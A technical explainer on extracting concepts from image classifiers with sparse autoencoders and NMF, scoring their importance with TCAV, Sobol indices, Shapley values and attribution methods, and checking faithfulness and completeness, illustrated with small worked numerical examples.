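### Working with thousands of concepts

A dictionary of this size covers the whole dataset, so the analyst extracts it once and can use it for every class. If the same wheel concept is active in police vans and tractors, the analyst can see this without matching concepts from two separate factorizations. However, the concepts are no longer sorted by class. To find the concepts for a class, Lim and colleagues count the patches in which each concept is active across all images of that class, then take the concepts with the highest counts.

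PatchSAE has 49,152 concepts, 64 for each of the 768 numbers in a CLIP token. Looking through them all at a minute each would take 819 hours, so Lim and colleagues use summary statistics to choose which to inspect: how often a concept is active, how strongly, and how many classes its activations are spread over. A concept confined to one class often shows something specific to that class, while one spread over many may capture a shared style. Many concepts that were rarely and weakly active and spread over many classes had no recognisable theme. Lim and colleagues also found a concept that responds to the word "MILK" in an image.

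Some dictionary entries may be dead, meaning they are never active. With the TopK rule, an entry that is never among a patch's k largest codes receives no correction during training, so it can remain useless. Fel and colleagues found no dead entries in their TopK SAE and, if their figures are proportions, about 6% in semi-NMF and 3% in convex NMF. When Choi and colleagues measure how much of a dictionary is in use, they exclude duplicates as well as dead entries. A dictionary can therefore have many more entries than distinct concepts.

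Analysts increasingly use language models to name the rest. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure of collecting the images or texts that activate an entry and asking a language model what they have in common. Such a model can propose a common theme for almost any set of images, so it makes sense to test the name on images the model wasn't given.

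Arranging the concepts in a hierarchy, with "dog" above "terrier", would let people browse from the top. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current SAE methods on visual data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They found that the concepts generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that establishing a good structure remained difficult.

### What changes when CLIP learns a new task

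Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study whether CLIP, when adapted to a particular task, detects new visual patterns or makes better use of patterns it already detected. This question would be awkward to answer with one small dictionary per class. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with written class names. The adaptation method, MaPLe, improves CLIP's accuracy on the task by adding a few trainable tokens while leaving the original weights unchanged.

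They trained the SAE on ordinary CLIP, applied it to both versions, and compared the most active concepts for each class. On a dataset of flower species, accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose from 56% to 88%. On average, 10.8 concepts per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 became highly active only after it. The results were similar for most of the 11 datasets. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes.

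EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, was the main exception. Accuracy rose from 43% to 73%, and an average of 4.1 concepts per class became highly active, compared with 6.9 that were highly active throughout. This is plausible, since satellite images look little like the ImageNet photographs the SAE was trained on.

A dictionary learned from the original model can describe the adapted one only in terms of old concepts, which is a weakness of this design. If MaPLe created a new pattern, the SAE might assign it to the nearest existing entry or leave it in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues repeated their classification tests with SAEs trained on the adapted model and found that the original dictionary transfers well, so it is unlikely to miss much, though it could still miss small changes.

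### Concepts that are active away from the object

*Into the Rabbit Hull* used its 32,000 concepts to study what DINOv2 provides for different tasks. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This activation disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the picture, so the concept was not simply detecting background. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not in this patch.

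Because transformer tokens exchange information, a concept can be active in one part of an image but depend on another. For example, a map of an "Elsewhere" concept for "rabbit" would highlight the grass, and an analyst looking for shortcuts might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on grass. Covering parts of the image and measuring the concept again would show that it depends on the rabbit.

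The pattern is more certain than its interpretation as negation. Only a few concepts (k) can be active per token, so on the rabbit's own patches, the concepts for ears, fur and face might displace a general "rabbit in the image" concept, leaving it active only in the background. Looking at the encoder's values before it discards the smaller ones, or retraining with a larger k, would help distinguish the two explanations.

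The study also found hundreds of concepts active only on register tokens. These concepts seem to respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting and motion blur, so an analyst who leaves out the register tokens would miss them. Three other concepts were active across the entire dataset and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

### When a small factorization is enough

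NMF is still better suited than an SAE to explaining one class of a ReLU classifier. Bhusal and colleagues use a form of NMF to extract 25 concepts per class from image crops. One person can look through 25 concepts in an afternoon, and a user who wants to know why a model rejects a certain casting doesn't need thousands more. The NMF solver also finds the best codes for each crop, while an SAE encoder approximates them in one pass.

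A small dataset can also rule out an SAE. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses 100 images per model and cuts each into 16 patches, so a model with 768 channels gives a matrix with 1,600 rows and about 1.2 million entries. An SAE with 3,840 concepts would have nearly five times as many parameters as the matrix has entries, and could memorise the patches without finding recurring concepts. The paper uses NMF for its ResNets and semi-NMF for its vision transformers, which is a sensible default at this scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still rare.

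An analyst who wants one dictionary for all classes can still use NMF rather than a sparse autoencoder, as long as the activations are non-negative and the analysis needs only one row per input. Schrodi and colleagues used NMF to extract 3,000 concepts for all of ImageNet from a ResNet-50. They trained all their models on a single consumer graphics card, and each run took at most two days.

An SAE is most useful when the model is a transformer, the data has millions of rows and the question spans many classes. An analyst with less data can still use an SAE already trained on the same model and layer. PatchSAE's concepts, learned from ImageNet, picked out the same things in other photo collections that contained them. In collections that didn't, the concepts were only weakly active or the images they retrieved made no sense, so a ready-made SAE is a poor choice for retinal scans or X-rays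 of castings.

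## Scoring how much each concept affects a prediction

A classifier doesn't have to use every pattern it computes. Nearly every photograph of a police van contains some asphalt, so asphalt segments form a coherent cluster. But when Ghorbani and colleagues scored ACE's concepts, they found that the "Police" lettering was important for the class and the asphalt wasn't.

Extraction can't show which concepts affect a prediction, because it chooses the dictionary D to reconstruct the activations and never runs h, the part of the network that turns activations into class scores. Suppose a class score in the toy example is the value of channel 2. The concept vector (2, 0, 1) then has no effect on the score, however much of it a patch contains, but no dictionary could reconstruct patches a and b without it. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards, which may be needed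 to describe the activations but not to recognise the dog. The analyst therefore has to measure importance separately, by changing the amount of a concept and measuring how the class score changes.

### The TCAV score

Patch e has activations (2, 1, 2), the sum of one unit of concept 1, whose vector is (2, 0, 1), and one unit of concept 2, whose vector is (0, 1, 1). If the class weights are w = (1, 1, 0), the class score is the sum of channels 1 and 2, so patch e scores 3.

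ACE uses the TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept vector. For each image, the analyst calculates the rate at which the class score changes in that direction (the directional derivative), then finds the share of images for which it is positive.

For patch e, the derivative is 2 for concept 1 and 1 for concept 2. The class score is linear, so every other image has the same derivatives, and the TCAV score is 1 for both concepts. A TCAV score at a linear last layer can only be 0 or 1, so it is useless for ranking concepts there.

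At earlier layers, the derivative varies between images, so the TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1. The score still depends only on the direction of each change, so a concept that raises the class score in 45 of 50 images gets 0.9 whether the increases are small or large.

The TCAV score also doesn't depend on whether the images contain the concept. Patch d contains none of concept 1, but it still counts toward that concept's score because adding the concept would raise the class score. A high TCAV score therefore means that the model would respond to the concept, not that the concept contributed to its actual predictions.

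In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues also object that a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, and that the derivatives of large networks are noisy. The noise grows with the number of layers between the chosen layer and the output, so TCAV scores should be least reliable at the early layers, where an analyst would look for textures.

### Concept strength times class weight

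ICE multiplies the derivative by the amount of the concept. Zhang and colleagues work at the last convolutional layer, where the class score is linear once the network has averaged over positions. They split the score as follows:

class score = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · w) + r · w + bias

Here zᵢ is the average code of concept i in the image, dᵢ is its concept vector, and r is the part of the averaged activations that the factorization did not reconstruct. The product zᵢ(dᵢ · w) is concept i's contribution.

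In patch e, concept 1 contributes 2 and concept 2 contributes 1, and these add up to the score of 3. In patch d, concept 1 contributes 0 and concept 2 contributes 3, so concept 1 is no longer credited for a patch that doesn't contain it.

The patch (0, 2, 1) has a class score of 2, but its best non-negative codes rebuild it as (0, 1.5, 1.5). Concept 2 contributes 1.5, and the residual 0.5 belongs to no concept. Kůr and colleagues stress that contributions add up to the score of the reconstructed activations, which may differ from the model's real score. An analyst who presents contributions as a breakdown of a prediction should therefore also show the residual.

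ICE averages the derivatives, which keeps their size and sign, whereas the TCAV score is only the share of derivatives that are positive. The 2023 framework paper by Fel and colleagues is therefore slightly misleading when it says that ICE uses the TCAV score.

The concept that contributes most to a class score may still not explain why the model predicted that class over another. Suppose a rival class has weights (1, 0, 0), so that patch e scores 3 for our class and 2 for the rival. Concept 1 contributes the most to our class's score, but it adds 2 to both scores, so our class scores higher only because of concept 2. To compare two classes, it makes more sense to divide the difference between their scores among the concepts, which gives 0 for concept 1 and 1 for concept 2.

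### CRAFT's Sobol indices

CRAFT borrows its importance score from sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output. It weakens all the concepts by random amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the class score involves each one, rather than calculating a derivative.

Let z be the codes of an image. CRAFT draws a mask M with one random number per concept, each independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and computes

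Y = h((z ⊙ M)D)

The symbol ⊙ means that each code is multiplied by its own mask value, so 0 removes the concept and 1 leaves it at full strength. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where M₋ᵢ stands for the mask values of all the other concepts. To get the numerator, hold those values fixed, vary only Mᵢ, and take the variance of the class score. Then average this variance over all settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance when every mask value changes.

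For patch e with w = (1, 1, 0), the masked score is Y = 2M₁ + M₂. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so Y has a variance of 4/12 + 1/12 = 5/12. The first term comes from M₁ and the second from M₂, so their indices are 4/5 and 1/5.

If we change the weights to w = (1, −1, 0), concept 2 lowers the class score instead of raising it. The masked score becomes 2M₁ − M₂, but its variance and both indices stay the same.

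| Score for concepts 1 and 2 in patch e | w = (1, 1, 0) | w = (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| TCAV score | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 4/5 and 1/5 | 4/5 and 1/5 |

A concept with a high Sobol index may thus be evidence against the class. An analyst can find the direction by removing the concept and checking whether the class score falls or rises. A concept's index can also differ from its share of the score. With the original weights, concept 2 contributes a third of the score but has an index of only a fifth, because variance depends on the square of the contribution.

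Sobol indices have the advantage of detecting concepts that matter only in combination. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the logical operation XOR to show that TCAV scores can miss such concepts. With two concepts, XOR gives 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. We can write it as the score z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, where the codes z₁ and z₂ are between 0 and 1.

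The derivative for concept 1 is then 1 − 2z₂, which is +1 in images without concept 2 and −1 in images with it. If half the images contain concept 2, the TCAV score of concept 1 is 0.5 and its average derivative is zero, so it appears to have no consistent effect. But in an image with both concepts, each has a total Sobol index of 1, because all the variance comes from their interaction. The two indices add up to 2, since each includes the whole interaction. Total indices add up to 1 only when the concepts don't interact.

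For real networks, CRAFT estimates the indices by sampling. It compares pairs of masks that differ only in the value for concept i, and estimates the numerator as half the average squared difference between their scores. With 32 starting masks and 25 concepts, this takes 32 × 26 = 832 runs of h per image. Each run takes less computation than a full pass through the network because it starts at the chosen layer instead of at the pixels.

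The masks vary each concept independently, although concepts in photographs generally don't vary that way. A mask might keep a chainsaw's blade at full strength and almost remove its engine, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The index then partly reflects the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Still, when Fel and colleagues removed or added concepts in order of importance, the Sobol ranking identified influential concepts better than the TCAV ranking did.

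### Shapley values over concepts

Yeh and colleagues instead divide up a completeness score, which is the share of the model's accuracy above chance that can be recovered from the concepts alone. They split this score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and call each concept's share its ConceptSHAP score.

The rule adds the concepts one at a time and records how much the completeness score rises when concept i joins. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. Written as a formula, with η(S) for the completeness of a set S and K for the number of concepts, the value of concept i is

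sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept 2 alone has 0.5, and together they reach 0.8. Concept 1 adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.45. Concept 2 adds 0.5 or 0.2, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8. In the XOR example, each concept has a completeness of 0 alone and the two together have 1, so each gets 0.5.

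ConceptSHAP measures how useful a concept is for predicting the correct labels, not whether it raises or lowers a class score. A concept that rules out a class improves accuracy, so it gets a positive value. Yeh and colleagues also offer a per-class version that shows which concepts matter most to each class.

Near-duplicate concepts can make an important pattern look unimportant. If ACE's wavy and calm ocean concepts carried the same information, and either alone gave a completeness of 0.8, each would receive a score of 0.4. Merging them would give one concept with a score of 0.8, which might put it at the top of the ranking. Contributions have the same problem when an extraction method splits one pattern's code between two concept vectors. It therefore makes sense to look for duplicates before comparing scores.

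The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of concepts. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, and 25 have over 33 million. Computing completeness for each subset requires fitting a mapping from its concepts back to the activations, and Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network for this. With more than a handful of concepts, an analyst has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

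### Importance scores as attribution methods

Heatmap methods measure how a class score depends on each pixel. Fel and colleagues argue that measuring concept importance is the same problem, with codes in place of pixels. They write the class score as h(zD) and treat the codes z as the input, so any attribution method can be applied. In this view, the TCAV score comes from the simplest heatmap method, the plain derivative, and CRAFT's Sobol indices come from a heatmap method that masks regions of an image.

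Fel and colleagues derive seven more concept scores by the same substitution:

- **Gradient × input** multiplies the derivative for each code by the code.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the derivative while all codes grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplies it by the code.
- **Occlusion** sets one code to zero and records how much the class score drops.
- **RISE** averages the class score over random masks that leave the concept at full strength.
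- **SmoothGrad** averages the derivative over copies of the codes with random noise added.
- **VarGrad** uses the variance of those noisy derivatives instead of their average.
- **HSIC** measures the statistical dependence between the class score and random masks that switch concepts on and off.

They prove that the first four are optimal at the last layer on three tests of whether a ranking matches the model's behaviour. The first test removes concepts in order of importance, and the second adds them in that order. The third removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the class score with the importance of the removed concepts.

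The core of the proof is short. When the class score is linear, removing a set of concepts lowers it by the sum of their contributions, whatever the order of removal. The fastest way to lower the score is therefore to remove the largest contribution first, and any method that ranks the concepts by contribution is optimal. For patch e with w = (1, 1, 0), gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give 2 and 1, the same numbers as ICE. RISE gives 2.5 and 2, because the other concept's mask averages one half, but the order is the same. (The paper's appendix gives half the correct value for integrated gradients, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the ranking.)

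The correlation test requires the importance values to increase linearly with the contributions, not just to rank them in the right order. All four methods meet this requirement.

The other methods lack this guarantee. At the last layer, the plain derivative and SmoothGrad both reduce to dᵢ · w, which doesn't depend on how much of the concept is in the image. For patch d, they rank concept 1 above concept 2, although the patch contains only concept 2. VarGrad gives zero for every concept because the derivative of a linear function is constant.

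Sobol indices rank the concepts correctly at the last layer if all contributions are positive, since squaring positive numbers preserves their order. The ranking can be wrong if some contributions are negative. With w = (1, −3, 0), concepts 1 and 2 contribute 2 and −3 in patch e, and their Sobol indices are 4/13 and 9/13. Someone using this ranking to lower the class score would remove concept 2 first, which would raise the score from −1 to 2.

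The result depends on three assumptions. The class score must be the raw score, not the probability the network computes from it, because the conversion to a probability isn't linear. Removing a concept must mean setting its code to zero. This is natural for NMF, where zero means the concept is absent, but less natural for principal component analysis with the averages subtracted, where zero means an average amount. The starting point must be the reconstructed activations. "Optimal" means that a method gives the best possible ranking of the concepts it receives, so if the dictionary leaves out something the classifier uses, none of the four methods will find it.

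### When the class score isn't linear

If the activations come from an earlier layer, the layers after it make h non-linear, and the methods no longer give the same results. Suppose the class score is again the sum of channels 1 and 2 but can't exceed 2. Patch e's two channels sum to 3, so it scores 2.

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
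| Insertion (the score with only this concept present) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley values of the class score | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Gradient × input gives zero for both concepts because the score is at its limit, where small changes to either concept don't affect it. TCAV would count the patch as one where neither concept raises the score. Occlusion gives concept 2 zero because concept 1 alone is enough to reach the limit. Only integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the actual score, but they divide it differently between the concepts.

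Occlusion measures how a prediction changes when a concept is removed, while insertion measures the effect of the concept on its own. Both scores are valid, so the analyst has to decide which effect to measure before choosing a method.

Kůr and colleagues prove that gradient × input, occlusion and insertion give the same result whenever the score is linear in the codes. For smooth non-linear scores, they bound the gap between the sum of the contributions and the real score. In their experiments with a non-linear decoder, however, the bound was hundreds to thousands of times larger than the actual error, so it offers little practical reassurance. At an earlier layer, an analyst would do better to apply two or three of these methods and check whether they rank the same concepts highest.

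### Jerseys ahead of the ball

The best-known finding from these scores is that jerseys ranked above the ball for "basketball". The training data is probably the cause, since almost all the photographs that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey, so a network can use jerseys to predict the class.

ACE ranks concepts by TCAV score, which is the share of images in which moving the activations towards a concept raises the class score. "Jersey" ranks above "ball" because it raises the class score in a larger share of images, but the ball could still have a larger effect in the images where it is clearly visible.

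Ghorbani and colleagues have other evidence that jerseys matter. They pasted segments of the most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, and the network classified some collages of jerseys as basketball. This is evidence that the network can recognise the class from jerseys, but not that it relies on them more than on the ball. One could test that by covering the jerseys alone and then the ball alone in the same photographs, and comparing how far the class score drops.

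Some of ACE's other rankings are harder to explain from a quick look at the data. For "carousel", it ranked the lights as more important than the seats.

### Grouping images by the concept that decided them

Averaging importance scores over a whole class can mix the different ways a model recognises that class. For example, a ResNet50 recognises some zucchini photographs by the flower, some by the spotted skin, and others by slices, a stack or a vegetable garden. The averaged scores make every zucchini prediction seem to depend a little on all of these concepts.

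Fel and colleagues therefore calculate the contributions for each image separately. They use NMF concepts at the last layer, scored by integrated gradients, and build what they call a strategic cluster graph:

1. Write down the list of concept contributions for each image.
2. Place the images on a plane with UMAP, a program that puts images with similar lists close together.
3. Colour each image by the concept with the largest contribution.

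The graph is summarised by each concept's prevalence and reliability. Prevalence is how often the concept contributes most to the prediction for an image, and reliability is the share of those images that the network classifies correctly. For "lemon", the texture of the peel had a prevalence of 90%. A concept the researchers describe as a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%.

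That 40% comes from a small part of the data, because all the concepts other than peel texture share the remaining 10% of images. It also doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors, since photographs of piles may be harder to classify for other reasons.

The graph is more convincing as a way to examine particular mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon, and the top concept was peel texture, which the two fruits share. It also classified a cathedral roof as a lemon, because of a concept that normally responds to lemon wedges. A ranking for the whole class would have put peel texture first and would not have explained the mistake with the roof.

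The paper presents the Lens website as a collection of these graphs for every ImageNet class. The front page of Serre Lab's *LENS Project* describes a simpler use of the same scores, with a page for each class showing the ten concepts that matter most to a ResNet50. For "espresso", these include black coffee, foam, latte art and the cup's handle. The site labels the handle a bias.

Lens expresses a concept's importance as the percentage of the class score it supplies, summed over all images that the network assigns to the class. These percentages are harder to interpret when some contributions are negative. For example, with w = (1, −1, 0), patch e has a class score of 1 and contributions of 2 and −1, or 200% and −100%. An analyst who publishes such percentages should include the negative ones, because omitting them would hide the concepts that lower the class score.

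## Checking that the concepts account for what the model does

An importance score describes how the network responds to the concepts in the dictionary D. It can be accurate even if the dictionary leaves out half of what the network uses. Analysts therefore run further checks, which answer three separate questions:

- Does removing a high-ranked concept change the output?
- Do the concepts together reproduce the model's predictions?
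- Does the extraction method recover concepts that somebody planted in the images?

A method can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For instance, if each of a layer's 2,048 channels counts as a concept, the concepts reproduce every prediction exactly but don't help explain any of them.

### Removing and restoring parts of an image

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's ranking on 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes they had analysed. They matched each segment to its most similar concept, then removed the concepts in order of importance. Without the top five, Inception-V3 misclassified over 80% of the images it had previously got right. When they instead added concepts in the same order, the top five restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level.

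Because these edits change pixels, the result combines the effect of losing a concept with the effect of the hole left in the image. Jain and colleagues found that such holes can change a network's predictions by themselves. For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. This helps because holes alone should do similar damage in any order. But it doesn't control for the size of the holes, and the top concepts may cover more of the image than the others, since many of them show the object itself. A stricter comparison would remove the same area each time.

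ACE's segments also overlap, since every pixel belongs to one segment at each resolution. Removing a large segment that shows the front of a police van also removes the lettering and headlamps, which may belong to other concepts. The test therefore supports the top five concepts as a group more than their order.

### Pasting concepts onto a blank image

The jersey collages came from a test of whether the important concepts are enough for the network to predict the class without their usual arrangement. For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly in 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time (the paper says 0.001%, which must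 be a mistake).

These results show that the network can often recognise a class from loose pieces, but not that it ignores the arrangement in ordinary photographs, where both the pieces and the arrangement are available. Some pieces may also contain most of the object, because ACE's coarsest setting divides an image into only 15 segments. If the network recognises a stitched image of four nearly complete lionfish, we learn little about the role of spines or skin texture. Stitching low-ranked concepts from the same class would be a useful control for how much of the success depends on the ranking.

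### Removing concepts from the codes

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues edit the codes Z rather than the image. For a deletion curve, they set the codes to zero one concept at a time, starting with the most important, rebuild the activations as ZD, and run h on the result. For an insertion curve, they start with no concepts and add them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the class score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. Over more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by Sobol indices gave steeper curves in both tests than ranking them by TCAV scores. The advantage also held for concepts from other factorization methods, including PCA.

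For example, patch e of the toy matrix has a score of 3 with class weights (1, 1, 0), of which concept 1 contributes 2 and concept 2 contributes 1. Deleting concept 1 first gives scores of 3, 1 and 0, while deleting concept 2 first gives 3, 2 and 0. Researchers usually summarise such a curve by the area under it, which equals its average height if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

| Concept vectors | First concept deleted | Scores | Average height |
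|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | 3, 1, 0 | 1.25 |
| (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 3, 2, 0 | 1.75 |
| (2, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | 3, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

The first two rows compare rankings of the same concepts, and the better ranking has the lower curve. The third row uses a different dictionary, which makes patch e its own concept and combines both patterns into one. This dictionary gets the best result because one deletion removes the entire score. Deletion curves are a fair way to compare importance scores on a fixed dictionary, as Fel and colleagues do, but they favour dictionaries that put everything into one concept.

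The curves also start from the reconstructed activations rather than the original ones. For the patch (0, 2, 1), the deletion curve starts at 1.5 instead of the real score of 2, and the test does not measure the missing 0.5. A dictionary could therefore omit the pattern that determines the prediction and still produce steep curves for the patterns it contains.

### How edits to pixels and edits to codes differ

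Covering a jersey in a photograph removes its colour, its number and the outline of the player's shoulders. It also changes the activations at neighbouring positions, whose receptive fields include the jersey. If the class score drops, it depended on something in that region, but not necessarily on the jersey concept.

Setting the jersey code to zero removes only one direction from the activations, leaves the codes for arms and shoulders unchanged, and creates no artificial edge. A drop in the score shows that h responds to this direction, but not that the direction stands for jerseys. The analyst chose that name by looking at example patches, and the concept might also be active on flags. The edit may also produce activations that no photograph would.

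Schrodi and colleagues tested whether concepts correspond to parts of an image by removing those parts. When they removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the similarity between the activations and the concept they had identified as the blade fell sharply. When they removed an ostrich's head and neck, the two matching concepts were no longer among the five most similar to the activations. These results show that the concepts detect the parts. Schrodi and colleagues also take them as a sign that the concepts are faithful, which is too strong, because a network can detect a saw blade without using it to recognise a chainsaw.

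An analyst can combine the three edits. If covering the blade lowers both the blade's code and the class score, and zeroing the code alone lowers the class score by a similar amount, the results support both the concept's name and its importance score. If zeroing the code has little effect on the class score, the covered region probably mattered for another reason.

### Four ways to measure completeness

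A set of concepts is complete if it contains enough information to reproduce the model's predictions. Researchers measure completeness in several ways, which differ in how they turn concepts into predictions and what they compare those predictions with.

| Measure | From concepts to predictions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, as in ICE | the original h, applied to ZD | the model's own outputs |
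| Completeness score of Yeh and colleagues | a trained mapping back to the activations, then the original h | the correct labels |
| Completeness error of Kůr and colleagues | the best possible function of the codes | the model's own outputs |
| Accuracy of a concept classifier | a newly trained classifier | the correct labels |

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If each is right on 80% of images and they never fail on the same one, they disagree on 40% of images. A comparison with the labels can therefore miss the cases that an analyst wants to explain, such as the image of an astronaut that ResNet50 classifies as a shovel.

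If any function can be used to predict the model's outputs from the codes, almost any dictionary, even one with a single concept, is complete on a fixed set of images. As long as every image has different codes, a function can match the outputs without error by looking up each image. The measure is informative only when the analyst limits the kind of function and tests it on new images.

None of the four measures can confirm that the individual concepts are the right ones. Completeness shows whether the concept vectors together cover what the classifier needs, but thoroughly mixing those vectors would produce a set that covers it equally well.

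### A small error that changes the predicted class

The effect of a reconstruction error depends on its direction as well as its size. NMF rebuilds the patch (0, 2, 1), used again here, as (0, 1.5, 1.5). The squared error is 0.5, or 10% of the patch's squared length of 5, which seems small. But if a rival class has weights (0, 0, 1.5), the error raises the patch's score for that class from 1.5 to 2.25.

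| | Our class | Rival class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 | 1.5 | ours |
| Reconstructed activations | 1.5 | 2.25 | rival |

The reconstruction lowers channel 2, which our class's score depends on, and raises channel 3, which the rival's score depends on. NMF can't distinguish this error from an equally large one in a direction that affects neither score, because it never runs h.

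MCD, the subspace method by Vielhaben and colleagues, avoids the problem by keeping the remainder that lies outside all its concepts. If a linear classifier follows the chosen layer, the contributions of the concepts and this remainder add up exactly to the class score. Kůr and colleagues show that this guarantee is a special case of exact reconstruction.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the concepts are. Suppose MCD had found only the line through (0, 1, 1). Patch f, with activations (2, 2, 3) and a class score of 4, would split into (0, 2.5, 2.5) along the line and a remainder of (2, −0.5, 0.5). The concept would contribute 2.5 and the remainder 1.5. These add up to 4 even though one of the two patterns is missing from the explanation.

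The size of the remainder is therefore more informative than the exact sum. MCD evaluates its concepts by how much of the class's weight vector they cover. In this example, the line covers 25% of the squared length of (1, 1, 0) but supplies 62.5% of the score for patch f. The figures differ because the first depends only on the classifier's weights and the second also depends on the image, so it makes sense to report both.

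### How far reconstruction error limits the damage

Kůr and colleagues connect reconstruction error with completeness through a chain of inequalities:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Each error is a root mean square over images. The constant L is the largest factor by which h can magnify a change in the activations. For a single linear class score, it is the length of the weight vector. The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of L. The left-hand one holds because the completeness error is the smallest error over a set of functions that includes the original h applied to ZD.

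To test how tight the limits are, they split a ResNet-50 at two late layers and extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, including PCA, NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder. They fitted the concepts on half of a sample of 25,000 validation images and measured the errors on the other half, then repeated this with two more samples. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit at the last hidden layer and about a tenth after the last convolutional stage.

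The limit is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the whole reconstruction error points in the direction to which h is most sensitive. In practice, the error spreads over many directions, which reduces its effect to about 0.26 of the worst case. After the last convolutional stage, h also averages over 49 grid positions, where errors partly cancel, which multiplies the effect by about 0.38. Together, these reduce the effect to about 0.1 of the worst case.

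These ratios hardly varied between methods or numbers of concepts, so a dictionary with a smaller reconstruction error generally also had a smaller fidelity error. Kůr and colleagues then looked for better functions of the codes, but the best they could fit reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. This suggests that the original h recovers most of the usable information in the codes, and that the missing information was lost during extraction.

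Their errors are computed over all 1,000 class scores together. An analyst explaining one prediction usually cares about the two or three highest scores, and the average error doesn't show how often those scores change order.

### Adding the predictions to the factorization

FACE changes the extraction itself, so that NMF takes the classifier into account. Bhusal and colleagues minimise

½‖A − ZD‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q) with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

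Here p is the set of class probabilities that h computes from the original activations, and q is the set it computes from ZD. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p log(p/q). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the weight given to the predictions relative to the reconstruction.

In the example with the rival class, the original scores of 2 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. The reconstruction changes them to 0.32 and 0.68, a divergence of 0.19. Ordinary NMF does not include this divergence in its objective, while FACE may fit the activations less closely to reduce it.

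Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods on 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts each. Their deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve, so higher is better, whereas lower is better in the CRAFT paper.

| Network and method | Reconstruction error | Divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ResNet-34, CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
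| ResNet-34, FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| MobileNetV2, ICE | 0.117 | 0.469 | 0.916 | 0.346 |
| MobileNetV2, CRAFT | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| MobileNetV2, FACE | 0.180 | 0.221 | 0.974 | 0.882 |

ICE reconstructs the activations best but reproduces the class probabilities worst. This result and the nearly constant ratios that Kůr and colleagues measured can still both be right, because the divergence depends mainly on the classes with high probabilities. A small error in the scores of those classes can change it more than large errors in the scores of hundreds of other classes.

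Compared with CRAFT, FACE lowers the divergence only slightly on ResNet-34 but nearly halves it on MobileNetV2. FACE also has a lower reconstruction error on MobileNetV2, which is odd because CRAFT minimises only that error and should do at least as well on it as FACE, which also minimises a second term. If both methods factorized the same activations, some of FACE's advantage must come from its solver or starting point, not from the added term.

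The deletion scores have the weakness that patch e illustrated. FACE concentrates importance in fewer concepts than the other two methods, and this alone makes accuracy fall faster when the top concepts are removed. The test also used only images that the network had classified correctly, so the comparison doesn't cover the mistakes that CRAFT deliberately includes.

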